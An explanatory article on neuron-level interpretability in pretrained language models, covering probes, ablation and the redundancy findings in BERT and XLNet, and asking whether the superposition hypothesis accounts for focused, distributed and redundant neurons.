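# Redundant, focused and distributed neurons in pretrained transformers, and whether superposition explains them

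## What these studies call a neuron, and what focused, distributed and redundant mean

Neuron analysis is the study of what individual units in a neural network respond to and how much the network depends on each one. In natural language processing, much of this work between 2018 and 2022 dealt with pretrained language models, which are models trained once on a large amount of unlabelled text and then reused for other tasks. The best known is Google's BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (*BERT*, 2018) trained on about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia, chiefly by hiding 15% of the word pieces in each passage and making the network predict them.

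Researchers who looked inside BERT reported that a classifier could do without most of the model's neurons, and that some grammatical properties were concentrated in a few neurons while others were spread over hundreds. Other researchers, who try to reverse-engineer the computations inside such networks, later proposed the superposition hypothesis, which says that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features have to overlap. Whether the earlier findings were examples of superposition depends partly on what each group counted as a neuron, and the groups mostly counted different things.

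### Inside a transformer layer

BERT is a transformer, the architecture that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced. It splits text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of about 30,000. Each token gets a starting vector, called its embedding, which is a list of 768 numbers in BERT-base, the standard version. Twelve layers then revise this vector in turn, each in two steps.

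The first step is attention. For every token, the layer computes weights over all the tokens in the passage and adds up information from them in those proportions. This step moves information between words, so the vector for "bank" can reflect the word "river" earlier in the sentence.

The feed-forward block, also called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), comes next and processes each token separately. It multiplies the 768 numbers by a matrix to get 3,072 numbers, passes each of those through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by another matrix to get back to 768. In BERT this function is the GeLU, according to *MosaicBERT* (2023), a study of faster ways to train the model. The GeLU is a smooth curve that leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones to nearly zero.

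Neither step replaces the token's vector. Each adds its output to what was already there. If we leave out attention, normalisation and constant terms, a layer does this to a vector h:

h_new = h + W_out · σ(W_in · h)

Here W_in and W_out are the two matrices and σ is the nonlinear function, applied to each number separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and all the layers communicate through it. BERT departs slightly from this description because it follows the 2017 design, which rescales the whole sum after every addition (layer normalisation), whereas the GPT-style models that most circuits papers study rescale only the copy that each block takes in.

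There are two obvious places to look for neurons. One is the hidden state, the token's vector at the end of a layer. In BERT-base this vector has 768 coordinates, and each one is a hidden-state neuron. *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020) counts the embedding as a layer, which gives BERT-base 13 × 768 = 9,984 neurons. The other place is the middle of the feed-forward block, just after the nonlinear function. Each of the 3,072 numbers there is an MLP neuron. BERT-base has twelve blocks and so 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 MLP neurons, none of which are among the 9,984 hidden-state neurons.

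Papers differ in what they call a neuron. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021), a survey of the field, uses the word for any single output dimension of any component, including each of the 64 outputs of an attention head. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020) also uses it for one dimension of a representation, even when that representation is the output of a whole transformer block. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) uses it only for MLP neurons and explicitly excludes the residual stream. By that definition, most BERT-era neuron papers did not study neurons. The difference matters for a geometric reason explained below.

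### Activations, probes and ablation

A neuron's activation is the number it takes on a given token. A given hidden-state neuron in layer 5 might stand at 0.9 on one word of a sentence and at −0.2 on the next. On its own such a number means nothing, and to interpret it researchers need text in which someone has already labelled the words. Sajjad and colleagues illustrate the usual labels with one short sentence:

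| Word | Part of speech | Semantic tag | Chunk | CCG supertag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obama | NNP | PER | B-NP | NP |
| receives | VBZ | ENS | B-VP | ((S\NP)/PP)/NP |
| Netanyahu | NNP | PER | B-NP | NP |
| in | IN | REL | B-PP | PP/NP |
| the | DT | DEF | B-NP | NP/N |
| capital | NN | REL | I-NP | N |
| of | IN | REL | B-PP | (NP\NP)/NP |
| USA | NNP | GEO | B-NP | NP |

(The table here departs from theirs in two places. They print NP as the part of speech of "USA", evidently a slip for NNP, and their supertag for "receives" also marks the sentence as declarative.)

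Part-of-speech tags are fine-grained grammatical classes. For example, NNP is a singular proper noun and VBZ is a third-person singular present-tense verb. Durrani and colleagues use 44 of these tags, taken from the Penn Treebank, a standard hand-annotated corpus. Their 73 semantic tags come from the Parallel Meaning Bank and record what kind of meaning a word contributes. "Obama" and "USA" are both proper nouns, but the first is tagged as a person (PER) and the second as a geopolitical entity (GEO). Syntactic chunking, which has 22 labels, divides a sentence into short flat phrases. The prefix B- marks the word that begins a phrase and I- marks a word inside it, so in the noun phrase "the capital", "the" gets B- and "capital" gets I-.

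CCG supertags come from Combinatory Categorial Grammar, in which a word's label specifies what the word combines with and what results. A forward slash means that the word needs something to its right, and a backslash means that it needs something to its left. The label of "receives" is read from the outside in. The verb takes a noun phrase on its right ("Netanyahu"), then a prepositional phrase on its right ("in the capital of USA"), then a noun phrase on its left ("Obama"), and the result is a sentence, S. Every pattern of combination needs its own label, so there are 1,272 labels. Durrani and colleagues regard supertagging as almost equivalent to parsing the sentence.

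A property, in what follows, is a single label of this sort, such as "interjection" or "location". To find out whether BERT's activations carry a property, researchers train a probe. They run BERT over the labelled text, record the activations for each word (for a word that BERT splits into pieces, usually those of the last piece), and train a small classifier to predict the label from these numbers alone. BERT itself does not change. The classifier is usually linear. For each label t it computes a score

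score(t) = w(t,1)·a(1) + w(t,2)·a(2) + … + w(t,D)·a(D)

where the a's are the activations and the w's are weights that it learns. It then turns the scores into probabilities. When the probe takes in all thirteen layers of BERT-base at once, D is 9,984, and with 44 part-of-speech tags there are 439,296 weights to learn. A large weight, positive or negative, suggests that the neuron matters for the label, and sorting the neurons by weight gives a neuron ranking. It is only a suggestion, since the weights describe the probe.

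Ablation is a more direct test. The researcher sets chosen activations to zero, or to some other fixed value, and observes what gets worse. This can be done in two places, and papers are easy to misread if one confuses them. Durrani and colleagues zero the activations after BERT has finished computing, as they enter the trained probe, so their test shows which neurons the probe depends on. Zeroing an activation inside the running model, and letting the later layers compute with the altered vector, shows whether the model itself uses the neuron. This second test is messier because, as Durrani and colleagues note, removing supposedly unimportant neurons in a low layer directly affects the important ones above it.

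### Focused, distributed and redundant

A property is focused if a probe can predict it from a few neurons, and distributed if the probe needs many. There is no agreed cut-off, so the terms are mostly used to compare properties. Sajjad and colleagues also call a neuron focused if it learns a single concept, and they use "group neurons" for neurons that represent a concept only in combination.

Dalvi and colleagues use "redundant" in a broader sense than the everyday one. They apply it to neurons with highly similar activations, but when they consider a particular task, they also apply it to neurons that are irrelevant to that task. If only one neuron in BERT tracked whether a passage is about sport, it would still be redundant for part-of-speech tagging, because a classifier trained on the other neurons would do just as well. So "most neurons are redundant" can mean that the network stores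 the same information many times over, or that most of what it stores has no bearing on the task.

Focus and redundancy are separate questions. For example, suppose a probe has to tell verbs from other words using ten neurons.

- One neuron is 1 on verbs and 0 on everything else, and the other nine carry unrelated information. The property is focused, and the nine are redundant for this task because they are irrelevant.
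- All ten neurons are 1 on verbs and 0 on everything else. A single neuron still suffices, so a count of the neurons needed comes out exactly as before. Yet the property is present in all ten, and any nine are redundant as copies.
- Each neuron is only slightly higher on verbs than on other words, with a good deal of random variation of its own. The probe does best by averaging all ten, since each one it loses costs it some accuracy. The property is distributed and no neuron is redundant.

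In the first two cases, a researcher who keeps only the best neuron gets the same perfect score. To tell the cases apart, the researcher can discard that neuron and train a new probe on the rest. The new probe fails if there was one dedicated neuron, but still scores perfectly if there were ten copies. A paper that reports a small sufficient set has therefore shown that a few neurons are enough to detect the property, not that only a few neurons encode it.

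### Why the choice of axes matters

So far a neuron has meant a coordinate, and coordinates depend on the chosen set of axes, called a basis. For example, rotating the grid on a map changes a point's coordinates without moving the point.

Take a network with only two neurons. The first is 1 if the word is a verb and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the word starts with a capital letter and 0 otherwise. Now rotate the whole space by 45 degrees, so that a word at (x, y) moves to ((x − y)/√2, (x + y)/√2):

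| Word | Neuron 1 (verb) | Neuron 2 (capital) | Neuron 1, rotated | Neuron 2, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| run | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| The | 0 | 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| Run | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |

Before the rotation, one neuron is enough to tell whether a word is a verb. Afterwards neither neuron is enough on its own, because the rotated first neuron is 0 for both "the" and "Run", and the rotated second is 0.71 for both "run" and "The". But a probe that adds the two rotated values and divides by √2 still gets exactly 1 for the verbs and 0 for the other words, so a linear probe on both neurons is as accurate as before. The rotation loses no information, but it turns a focused property into a distributed one.

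The rotated neurons also each respond to two unrelated features, being a verb and having a capital letter. Such mixed responses are usually a sign of superposition, but here the two dimensions have room for both features. Gurnee and colleagues note more generally that a network with no more features than dimensions can still have neurons with mixed responses if its features lie at an angle to the axes. Features can spread across far more neurons in 768 dimensions than in two. A feature that points in a random direction puts roughly 1/√768 of its magnitude, under 4%, on each coordinate.

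Whether we should expect features to lie along the axes depends on what the network does with the numbers. The MLP applies a nonlinear function to each of the 3,072 numbers separately, so rotating the axes at this point would change what the network computes. The original transformer used the simplest such function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Applied to the vector (1, −1), it gives (1, 0). If we first rotate the vector by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which the function leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Circuits researchers therefore call these axes a privileged basis.

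Privileged axes give training some reason to align features with neurons. If two features that should vary independently share a neuron, the nonlinear function acts on their sum, and each can distort the other. Giving each feature its own neuron avoids this. However, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) stress in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a privileged basis does not guarantee that features will align with it. They regard such a basis as the minimum condition for asking whether a neuron is interpretable.

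The residual stream has no such built-in reason to favour its individual coordinates. Layers take information from it and add information to it through matrices, and a matrix can absorb any rotation. If a later layer computes W·h, replacing h with R·h, where R is a rotation, and W with W·R⁻¹ leaves the product unchanged. Making the corresponding change to every matrix that touches the stream changes the meaning of every hidden-state neuron, but the model's outputs stay the same, apart from a small dependence on the axes in layer normalisation. In practice, some coordinates do stand out in trained models. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) provisionally attribute this to the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training.

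The BERT-era papers count neurons in the hidden state, where the network's design gives the individual axes almost no special status. When such a paper reports that a property takes forty neurons, that number may reflect how BERT organises its knowledge of language, or it may only reflect the angle between the property's direction and axes that could have pointed elsewhere.

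## 2015 to 2019: single neurons in recurrent translation and language models

Before transformers took over, researchers had already found neurons with readable roles in recurrent networks, which read a text one piece at a time and carry a vector of numbers forward from each step to the next. The most common kind was the LSTM (long short-term memory). Its vector consists of memory cells, and at every step the network updates each cell separately:

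c_new = f · c_old + i · g

Here g is a candidate value between −1 and 1. The gates f and i are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old value to keep and how much of g to add. If f stays near 1 and i near 0, the cell holds its value over many steps. The network squashes each cell's value, multiplies it by a third gate and passes the result on. The vector of these results is the LSTM's hidden state, and each coordinate is a hidden-state neuron.

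An LSTM's gates act on one coordinate at a time, so rotating the axes would change what the network computes. LSTMs therefore have a privileged basis, which makes it less surprising to find a meaningful single neuron in an LSTM than in BERT's hidden state.

### Cells for quotation marks, line length and sentiment

Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and of the Linux kernel's source code. They coloured the text by the value of one cell at a time and looked for patterns. One cell started high at the beginning of each line and decayed with every character until the line ended. Others switched on inside quotation marks or code comments, and one grew stronger as the code became more deeply indented. During training, the error signal reached back only 100 characters, yet the quotation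 cell tracked quotes of about 230 characters. These are hand-picked examples, and Karpathy and colleagues did not remove the cells to see whether the predictions got worse.

The best-known neuron of the period is the sentiment unit that Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) at OpenAI reported in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They spent a month training a single-layer LSTM variant with 4,096 units to predict the next byte of text in 82 million Amazon product reviews, without sentiment labels. They then trained a linear probe on its activations to classify reviews as positive or negative, and found that the probe relied mostly on one unit. On IMDB film reviews, a threshold on this unit gave 92.30% accuracy, against 92.88% for a probe on all 4,096 units. When they fixed the unit's value at 1, the network generated mostly favourable reviews. At −1 it generated mostly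 unfavourable ones, though some of these still contained positive sentences.

Radford and colleagues concluded that this one unit held almost all the sentiment information in the model. Their accuracy figures show only that the unit is sufficient. In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (2019), Donnelly and Roegiest tested whether it was also necessary by removing it. Their classifier lost very little accuracy and in some cases may even have improved. They also found that 100 randomly chosen neurons did better than the sentiment unit alone. So sentiment was easy to read from one neuron but was also present across many others. These findings don't contradict the steering result, which shows that the unit influences the network's own output.

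Later work on transformers looks for sentiment along a direction in activation space rather than in one neuron. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* describes a single direction that mostly captures sentiment across a range of models. In *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026), removing such a direction from the residual streams of three recent models lowered accuracy on a sentiment benchmark by 5 to 37 percentage points, while removing random directions of the same size lowered it by at most 0.88 points. However, the classifier used to detect sentiment was trained before the removal and not retrained, so we can't tell whether a new classifier could have found sentiment elsewhere.

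### Doubts from image recognition

If a neuron responds to one thing only, it is tempting to assume that the network depends on it. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this on image classifiers at DeepMind. They measured how selective each unit was for one class of image:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation on its favourite class and μ_rest its average over all the others. A unit that averages 0.9 on cats and 0.1 on everything else scores 0.8. They then set units to zero one at a time and recorded how much the network's error grew.

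Selectivity predicted this damage poorly. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and its importance was 0.095. In a convolutional network for small photographs it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less, though nearly all of this correlation came from the early layers. Morcos and colleagues warned that methods built around highly selective units may mislead. They had measured selectivity for classes, and noted that it was unclear whether the result would carry over to units selective for features. Past tense is an example of such a feature in a translation LSTM.

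Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) confirmed in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that removing one unit from an image classifier barely changes its overall accuracy, but they also found that it badly damages accuracy on a few classes. Such damage has little effect on overall accuracy because, in a classifier with 1,000 equally common classes, failing completely on one class lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. Whether a neuron looks important can therefore depend on whether researchers measure the whole task or only the part that the neuron serves.

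### Linguistic Correlation Analysis

The early finds in language models came from inspection, or from a probe in which one neuron happened to dominate the weights. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018), from a group at the Qatar Computing Research Institute and MIT, proposed a systematic method called Linguistic Correlation Analysis. It ranks all the neurons of a network by how much they matter for a set of linguistic labels.

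They applied it to two kinds of LSTM. One was a translation system, in which an encoder reads the source sentence and a decoder writes the translation. They studied the encoder, which has 2,000 neurons. Its two layers each read in both directions, with 500 units per direction. The other LSTM was a language model that reads from left to right. They trained the probe on 20,000 sentences that automatic taggers had labelled.

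The probe is the linear (logistic) classifier described earlier, which Dalvi and colleagues trained to minimise

loss = −Σ log P(correct label) + λ₁ · Σ|w| + λ₂ · Σw²

The first term penalizes wrong predictions, and the other two penalize large weights. The L1 penalty is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and the L2 penalty is the sum of their squares. Using both is called the elastic net. The two penalties differ in how they treat similar neurons. Suppose two neurons both signal "verb", one at strength 1.1 and the other at strength 1, and the probe needs a total signal of 1.

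- Using only the stronger neuron takes a weight of 1/1.1 = 0.91. The L1 cost is 0.91 and the L2 cost is 0.83.
- Using both, with weights of 0.50 and 0.45, gives the same signal. The L1 cost is 0.95 and the L2 cost is 0.45.

When two neurons are almost equally good, L1 sets the weaker one's weight to zero, while L2 shares the weight between them. The penalty therefore influences whether a property looks focused or distributed. Radford and colleagues had used L1, which tends to single out a few units. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) used L2, which Sajjad and colleagues describe as suited to finding groups. Dalvi and colleagues wanted both kinds of neuron, so they set both λ₁ and λ₂ to 0.00001. This lowered accuracy on English part-of-speech tagging by about 0.6 percentage points compared with no penalty.

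To decide which neurons count as salient for a label, they sort the neurons by absolute weight and go down the list until the neurons taken so far hold 25% of the label's total weight. Here is how the rule works for a made-up probe with ten neurons:

| Label | Absolute weights | Total | 25% of total | Salient neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 5.5 on one neuron, 0.5 on each of the other nine | 10 | 2.5 | 1 |
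| Noun | 1 on each of the ten | 10 | 2.5 | 3 |

The count of salient neurons is the number of top-weighted neurons needed to reach a quarter of the total weight. It is one for "month", where a single neuron holds 55% of the weight, and three for "noun", where the top two hold only 20%. When the weight is spread evenly, the count grows with the number of neurons that share it, so 200 neurons would give a count of 50. The count understates the spread because it includes only the neurons with the largest weights. If 40 neurons hold the first quarter, the other three quarters must be spread over at least 120 more.

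Ranking neurons for a whole task, such as all the part-of-speech tags together, takes one more step, because the neurons for a label with small weights would otherwise never reach the top of the list. For each label, the algorithm collects the neurons needed to reach a very small share of that label's weight, say 1%, and puts them at the top of the ranking. Then it raises the share a little, adds any new neurons, and repeats until it reaches 100%. In the example above, the month neuron enters at the first step, together with one of the noun neurons.

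### Months in a couple of neurons, nouns in dozens

In the translation models, the number of neurons that held a quarter of the weight differed greatly between labels. Months of the year needed only a couple. The end-of-sentence marker, English question adverbs such as "when" and "where", and German postpositions each needed fewer than ten. Nouns, verbs and adjectives needed several dozen, and place names were also very distributed. Dalvi and colleagues connect this with the linguistic distinction between closed classes, such as months and postpositions, whose members are few and fixed, and open classes, such as nouns, verbs and places, which keep gaining new words.

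One possible reason for the difference is that there are only twelve month names, so a network can detect the category by reacting to those twelve words. No list that short would identify nouns. The number of neurons may therefore reflect how many different words and contexts a label covers as much as how the network organises grammar.

Some of the top neurons were easy to interpret. One responded positively to verbs in the third-person present ("Supports") and negatively to verbs in the past ("misappropriated"). Another responded to numbers. The ten words that most strongly activated a neuron for months were nine months and "presidential". A neuron for negation responded to "no", "not" and "nothing", but also to "appeal". The method also found neurons that several labels shared, such as neurons for all forms of adjective. Other neurons were only for comparatives or superlatives.

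Durrani and colleagues later applied the same method to BERT, which has a different architecture, and reported counts for a larger set of properties.

### Masking and retraining

To check the ranking, Dalvi and colleagues kept only the top or bottom part of it and measured how well the probe could still label words. They did this in two ways. In masking, the probe stays as it is, and every activation outside the chosen part becomes zero. In retraining, they train a new probe on the chosen neurons alone. The results for English part-of-speech tagging were as follows, in per cent of words labelled correctly:

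| Neurons kept | Translation, masked | Translation, retrained | Language model, masked | Language model, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 93.5 | 93.5 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| Top 20% | 84.1 | 91.2 | 72.4 | 89.4 |
| Top 10% | 69.8 | 89.1 | 54.2 | 85.8 |
| Bottom 20% | 21.5 | 87.2 | 24.7 | 79.2 |
| Bottom 10% | 15.8 | 80.6 | 18.4 | 62.4 |

Masking alone makes the bottom 10% of the translation model's neurons look less useful than they are. When Dalvi and colleagues masked all the other neurons, the probe got 15.8% of the words right, hardly better than the 14.3% it scored when they made the penalties so strong that it could learn nothing. A new probe trained on the same 200 neurons got 80.6% right.

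The earlier example of ten neurons that are all 1 on verbs and 0 elsewhere explains how both can be true. Suppose a probe gives each neuron a weight of 0.1 and calls a word a verb if the sum exceeds 0.5. If we keep two neurons and zero the rest, the sum on a verb is 0.2, so the probe never predicts a verb, even though either neuron alone identifies verbs perfectly. A new probe trained on those two neurons would give each a weight of 0.5 and make no mistakes. A neuron can also have a weight near zero because the probe put the weight on a similar neuron instead. It then contributes almost nothing under masking, but a new probe can still use it.

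Masking therefore measures how much one probe relies on the chosen neurons, and retraining measures what can be read from them. The 65-point gap for the bottom 10% means that information about grammatical class was present far beyond the neurons that the first probe used. It was not spread evenly, since the top 10% still beat the bottom 10% by 8.5 points after retraining, and by 23.4 points in the language model. Averaged over all tasks, the difference was 12.8 points for the translation models and 25.5 for the language models. Dalvi and colleagues speculate that translation models distribute information more widely, but add that the difference could come from the architecture, because the translation encoder reads in both directions and the language model in only one.

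The accuracies look less impressive next to a simple baseline, a table that gives every word its most frequent tag and unknown words the most frequent tag overall. This table scores 91.6% on the same English data. The probe on all 2,000 neurons beat it by 1.9 points, and the retrained probe on the top 10% fell 2.5 points short. Most of the probe's success could therefore come from recognising the word, not from grammatical information computed by the network. The 80.6% for the bottom neurons may show only that information about word identity is spread throughout the neurons. In two of the twelve combinations of model, language and task, the full probe scored below the table. The table is weaker on English semantic tagging, where it scores only 84.2%. On that task, the probe on all the translation model's neurons scored 90.1%, and the retrained probe on the top 10% scored 85.6%. Later critics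 of neuron probing addressed the wider problem that a probe may learn the task by itself.

### Neurons that recur in separately trained models

A probe finds only properties that someone has labeled, and a neuron that helps a probe may not matter to the translation system. The same group therefore developed a second method that needs no labels. It builds on *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015), which matched neurons across separately trained vision networks to see whether the networks had learned the same things. The group reasoned that separately trained translation systems should all learn any property that is important for translation, so a neuron with close counterparts in other models is likely to be important.

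Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, trained eighteen LSTM systems on United Nations documents. Fifteen translated from English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian or Spanish, with three systems per language, each trained on different sentences. The other three merely reproduced their English input. They ran the same text through all of them and scored each neuron x in one model by its best match anywhere in the others:

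MaxCorr(x) = max |ρ(x, y)|, over all neurons y in all other models

Here ρ is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if two neurons rise and fall together from word to word and −1 if one rises exactly as the other falls. The bars mean the sign is ignored. Dalvi and colleagues use the same score without the bars, which can matter. One tense neuron in an English–Arabic model had a correlation of 0.66 with a neuron in another Arabic model, but its best match in a French model had a correlation of −0.69. The French neuron tracked tense just as well, but with the sign reversed.

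Both teams tested the ranking by ablating neurons, setting them to zero in the encoder's output before the decoder used it. They measured translation quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches human reference translations. When Dalvi and colleagues removed the top 50 of their roughly 2,000 neurons, the translations lost 15 to 20 BLEU points, compared with 0.5 for the bottom 50. Bau and colleagues, who considered only the 500 neurons of the top layer, found a loss of 15 to 20 points for the top 50 and 2 to 3 points for the bottom 50. Some neurons therefore matter much more to these networks than others. This is compatible with the work of Morcos and colleagues, who had asked whether selectivity identifies the important units. Whether a neuron recurs in other models turned out to be a better guide to its importance, at least for translation.

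Removing neurons in the cross-model order hurt translation more than removing them in the order of the probe's part-of-speech or semantic rankings, so the neurons that best reveal a word's part of speech are not necessarily the ones a translation system most depends on. Starting from the bottom of the cross-model order hurt translation least. Many of the top cross-model neurons tracked a word's position in the sentence, which alone accounted for 92% of the variation in the highest-ranked neuron of one English–Spanish system. Others responded to punctuation, conjunctions and determiners.

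Bau and colleagues also ranked directions instead of neurons, using SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis), which finds combinations of neurons in one model that correlate with combinations in another. Removing only the top five directions lowered the BLEU score by about 15 points, roughly as much as removing fifty neurons. These directions mostly encoded the identity of the current input word, while the best individual neurons tended to encode position. So even in LSTMs, whose architecture favours individual neurons, some of the most important information was not aligned with single neurons.

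### Changing the tense of a translation

Bau and colleagues tested whether changing the value of a neuron that tracks tense would change the tense of a translation. They let the encoder read an English sentence as usual. For each verb they wanted to change, they then replaced the activation of the neuron that best predicted tense with a new value, computed from its average activations on past and present verbs, before the decoder wrote the translation. As they changed this value for "The committee supported the efforts of the authorities", the Spanish verb went from "apoyó" (supported) to "apoyaba" (was supporting) and then to "apoya" (supports).

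Across the English–Spanish test sentences, changing this one neuron turned past tense into present in 67% of cases and present into past in 49%. In many of the remaining cases the word had no tense at all. At the best setting, the translations lost about 2 BLEU points. Number and gender were harder to change. Even with five neurons, Bau and colleagues changed a noun's number in only 37% of cases and its gender in 21%, and changing more neurons did not help.

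They suggest that number and gender are more distributed than tense. That may be right, but they chose neurons that predicted each property well, and the decoder may not rely on those neurons. The tense experiment is stronger evidence because it succeeded. Changing one neuron was usually enough to change the tense, whatever other neurons carried it. The three systems that only copied English had much weaker counterparts of this neuron (absolute correlation at most 0.33), which suggests that it developed because translation required it.

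Grammatical number, which was hard to control in the translation system, looked much more concentrated in a language model. Lakretz and colleagues studied how an LSTM makes a verb agree with a subject several words earlier, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". They found that two units largely carried the information about number over such distances, and that other units, which tracked sentence structure, partly controlled these two. This task differs from changing a noun's number in translation, so the two results are compatible. Together they show that how focused or distributed number is depends on the network and what it uses the information for.

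## 2020: measuring redundancy in BERT and XLNet

The LSTM studies had found grammatical information in far more neurons than a probe needed. In 2020 Dalvi and colleagues in the Qatar group measured redundancy in two transformers, BERT-base and XLNet-base. XLNet-base is similar in size to BERT-base and learns by predicting words one after another. Each model has 9,984 hidden-state neurons, counting the embedding layer. They reported that 85% of BERT's neurons and 92% of XLNet's were redundant in general, and that a classifier for any single task could do without at least 92% of the neurons in either model.

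"Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models" distinguishes general redundancy, information that the network holds more than once, from task-specific redundancy, which also covers neurons that are irrelevant to the task.

Dalvi and colleagues trained classifiers for eleven tasks. Four involve labelling words (part-of-speech tagging, semantic tagging, chunking and CCG supertagging), each with about 150,000 words of training text. The other seven come from GLUE, a benchmark of tasks about whole sentences or pairs of sentences, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. For the GLUE tasks, the classifier's input was the vector of the classification token, a marker that both models add to every text so that one vector can represent the whole text. This vector summarises a sentence poorly in the pretrained models, so Dalvi and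 colleagues first fine-tuned BERT and XLNet on each GLUE task by continuing to train them on that task's labelled examples. For the four word-labelling tasks, they used the pretrained models unchanged.

### Clustering correlated neurons

To measure general redundancy, Dalvi and colleagues ran about 44,000 tokens of the Penn Treebank through each model, which gave every neuron a list of activations, one per word. They computed the correlation r between every pair of neurons, about 50 million pairs in all, and turned it into a distance:

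distance = 1 − |r|

Two neurons are at distance 0 if their activations are perfectly correlated or perfectly anticorrelated, and at distance 1 if they are uncorrelated. Average-linkage clustering then starts with each neuron in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. The distance between two clusters is the average distance over all pairs with one neuron from each. Merging stops when no two clusters are closer than a chosen threshold.

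Suppose three neurons, A, B and C, have |r| = 0.9 between A and B, 0.4 between A and C, and 0.35 between B and C. The distances, 1 − |r|, are then 0.1, 0.6 and 0.65. A and B merge first, and the distance from C to this pair is (0.6 + 0.65)/2 = 0.625. With a threshold of 0.3 the algorithm stops here with two clusters, while with a threshold of 0.7 it also adds C, leaving one.

Dalvi and colleagues then kept one randomly chosen neuron from each cluster, discarded the rest and trained new classifiers on the neurons they had kept. If accuracy did not fall much, they counted the discarded neurons as redundant. At a threshold of 0.7, they discarded 85% of BERT's neurons, and its average accuracy over the eleven tasks was 88.2%, compared with 88.3% with all the neurons.

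The 92% for XLNet makes it look more redundant than BERT, but the gap comes from the averaging. The figure for BERT is an average over all eleven tasks, and the figure for XLNet covers only the four word-labelling tasks. Averaging the published per-task results in the same way for both models removes the difference:

| Tasks (threshold 0.7) | BERT: neurons left | BERT: accuracy, all neurons → those left | XLNet: neurons left | XLNet: accuracy, all neurons → those left |
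|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four word-labelling tasks | 792 (92% discarded) | 93.0 → 93.8 | 830 (92% discarded) | 93.0 → 93.7 |
| Seven GLUE tasks | 1,885 (81% discarded) | 85.6 → 85.0 | 1,906 (81% discarded) | 84.8 → 85.5 |
| All eleven | 1,488 (85% discarded) | 88.3 → 88.2 | 1,514 (85% discarded) | 87.8 → 88.5 |

### What the 85% measures

If 85% of BERT's neurons really were spare, it would be hard to explain why a network would overlap its features, as the superposition hypothesis says it does. So it matters whether the discarded neurons were copies of the ones that were kept.

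At a threshold of 0.7, neurons in the same cluster need not behave alike. The algorithm merges clusters whose neurons are up to 0.7 apart on average, which corresponds to an average |r| as low as 0.3. Squaring r gives the share of one neuron's variance that the other can account for, which is only 9% when r is 0.3. In the example above, C shares 16% of its variance with A and 12% with B, yet at this threshold there is a one-in-three chance that C is the neuron chosen to represent all three. Dalvi and colleagues do not make this calculation. They print the activations of one cluster to show that its members behave alike, but that cluster comes from a threshold of 0.3.

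Their results for BERT at other thresholds show how much the figure depends on this choice:

| Threshold | Lowest average correlation for a merger | Shared variance at that correlation | Neurons discarded | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 81% | 19% | 88.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 49% | 51% | 88.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% | 72% | 88.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 9% | 85% | 88.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1% | 93% | 72.5% |

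About a fifth of BERT's neurons are redundant if "redundant" means nearly identical, and about half are if it also covers neurons that share half their variance. The classifiers' accuracy does not help to choose between these definitions, because it hardly changes until the threshold reaches 0.8. A classifier can lose neurons that have no close copy and still do well, either because the task doesn't need them or because it can reconstruct their information from several other neurons.

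"No loss" is also easier to achieve than it sounds, because the classifier on all the neurons was a weak baseline. On CCG supertagging, it had to learn 9,984 × 1,272 weights, or 12.7 million, from 150,000 words. It scored 89.8%, lower than the 91.6% of the classifier on the 792 remaining neurons, presumably because it had more weights than the data could determine.

Another experiment in the same paper gives a useful comparison, because Dalvi and colleagues also trained a classifier on each layer of BERT separately. A layer has 768 neurons, about as many as the 792 that remained after clustering. On the four word-labelling tasks, the clustered selection scored 96.2, 93.2, 91.6 and 94.1%, and layer 7 alone scored 96.2, 93.3, 91.9 and 95.1%. So taking one middle layer works at least as well as choosing one neuron from each cluster across the whole network. (The full-network scores in the two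 experiments differ by up to half a point, so small differences mean little.)

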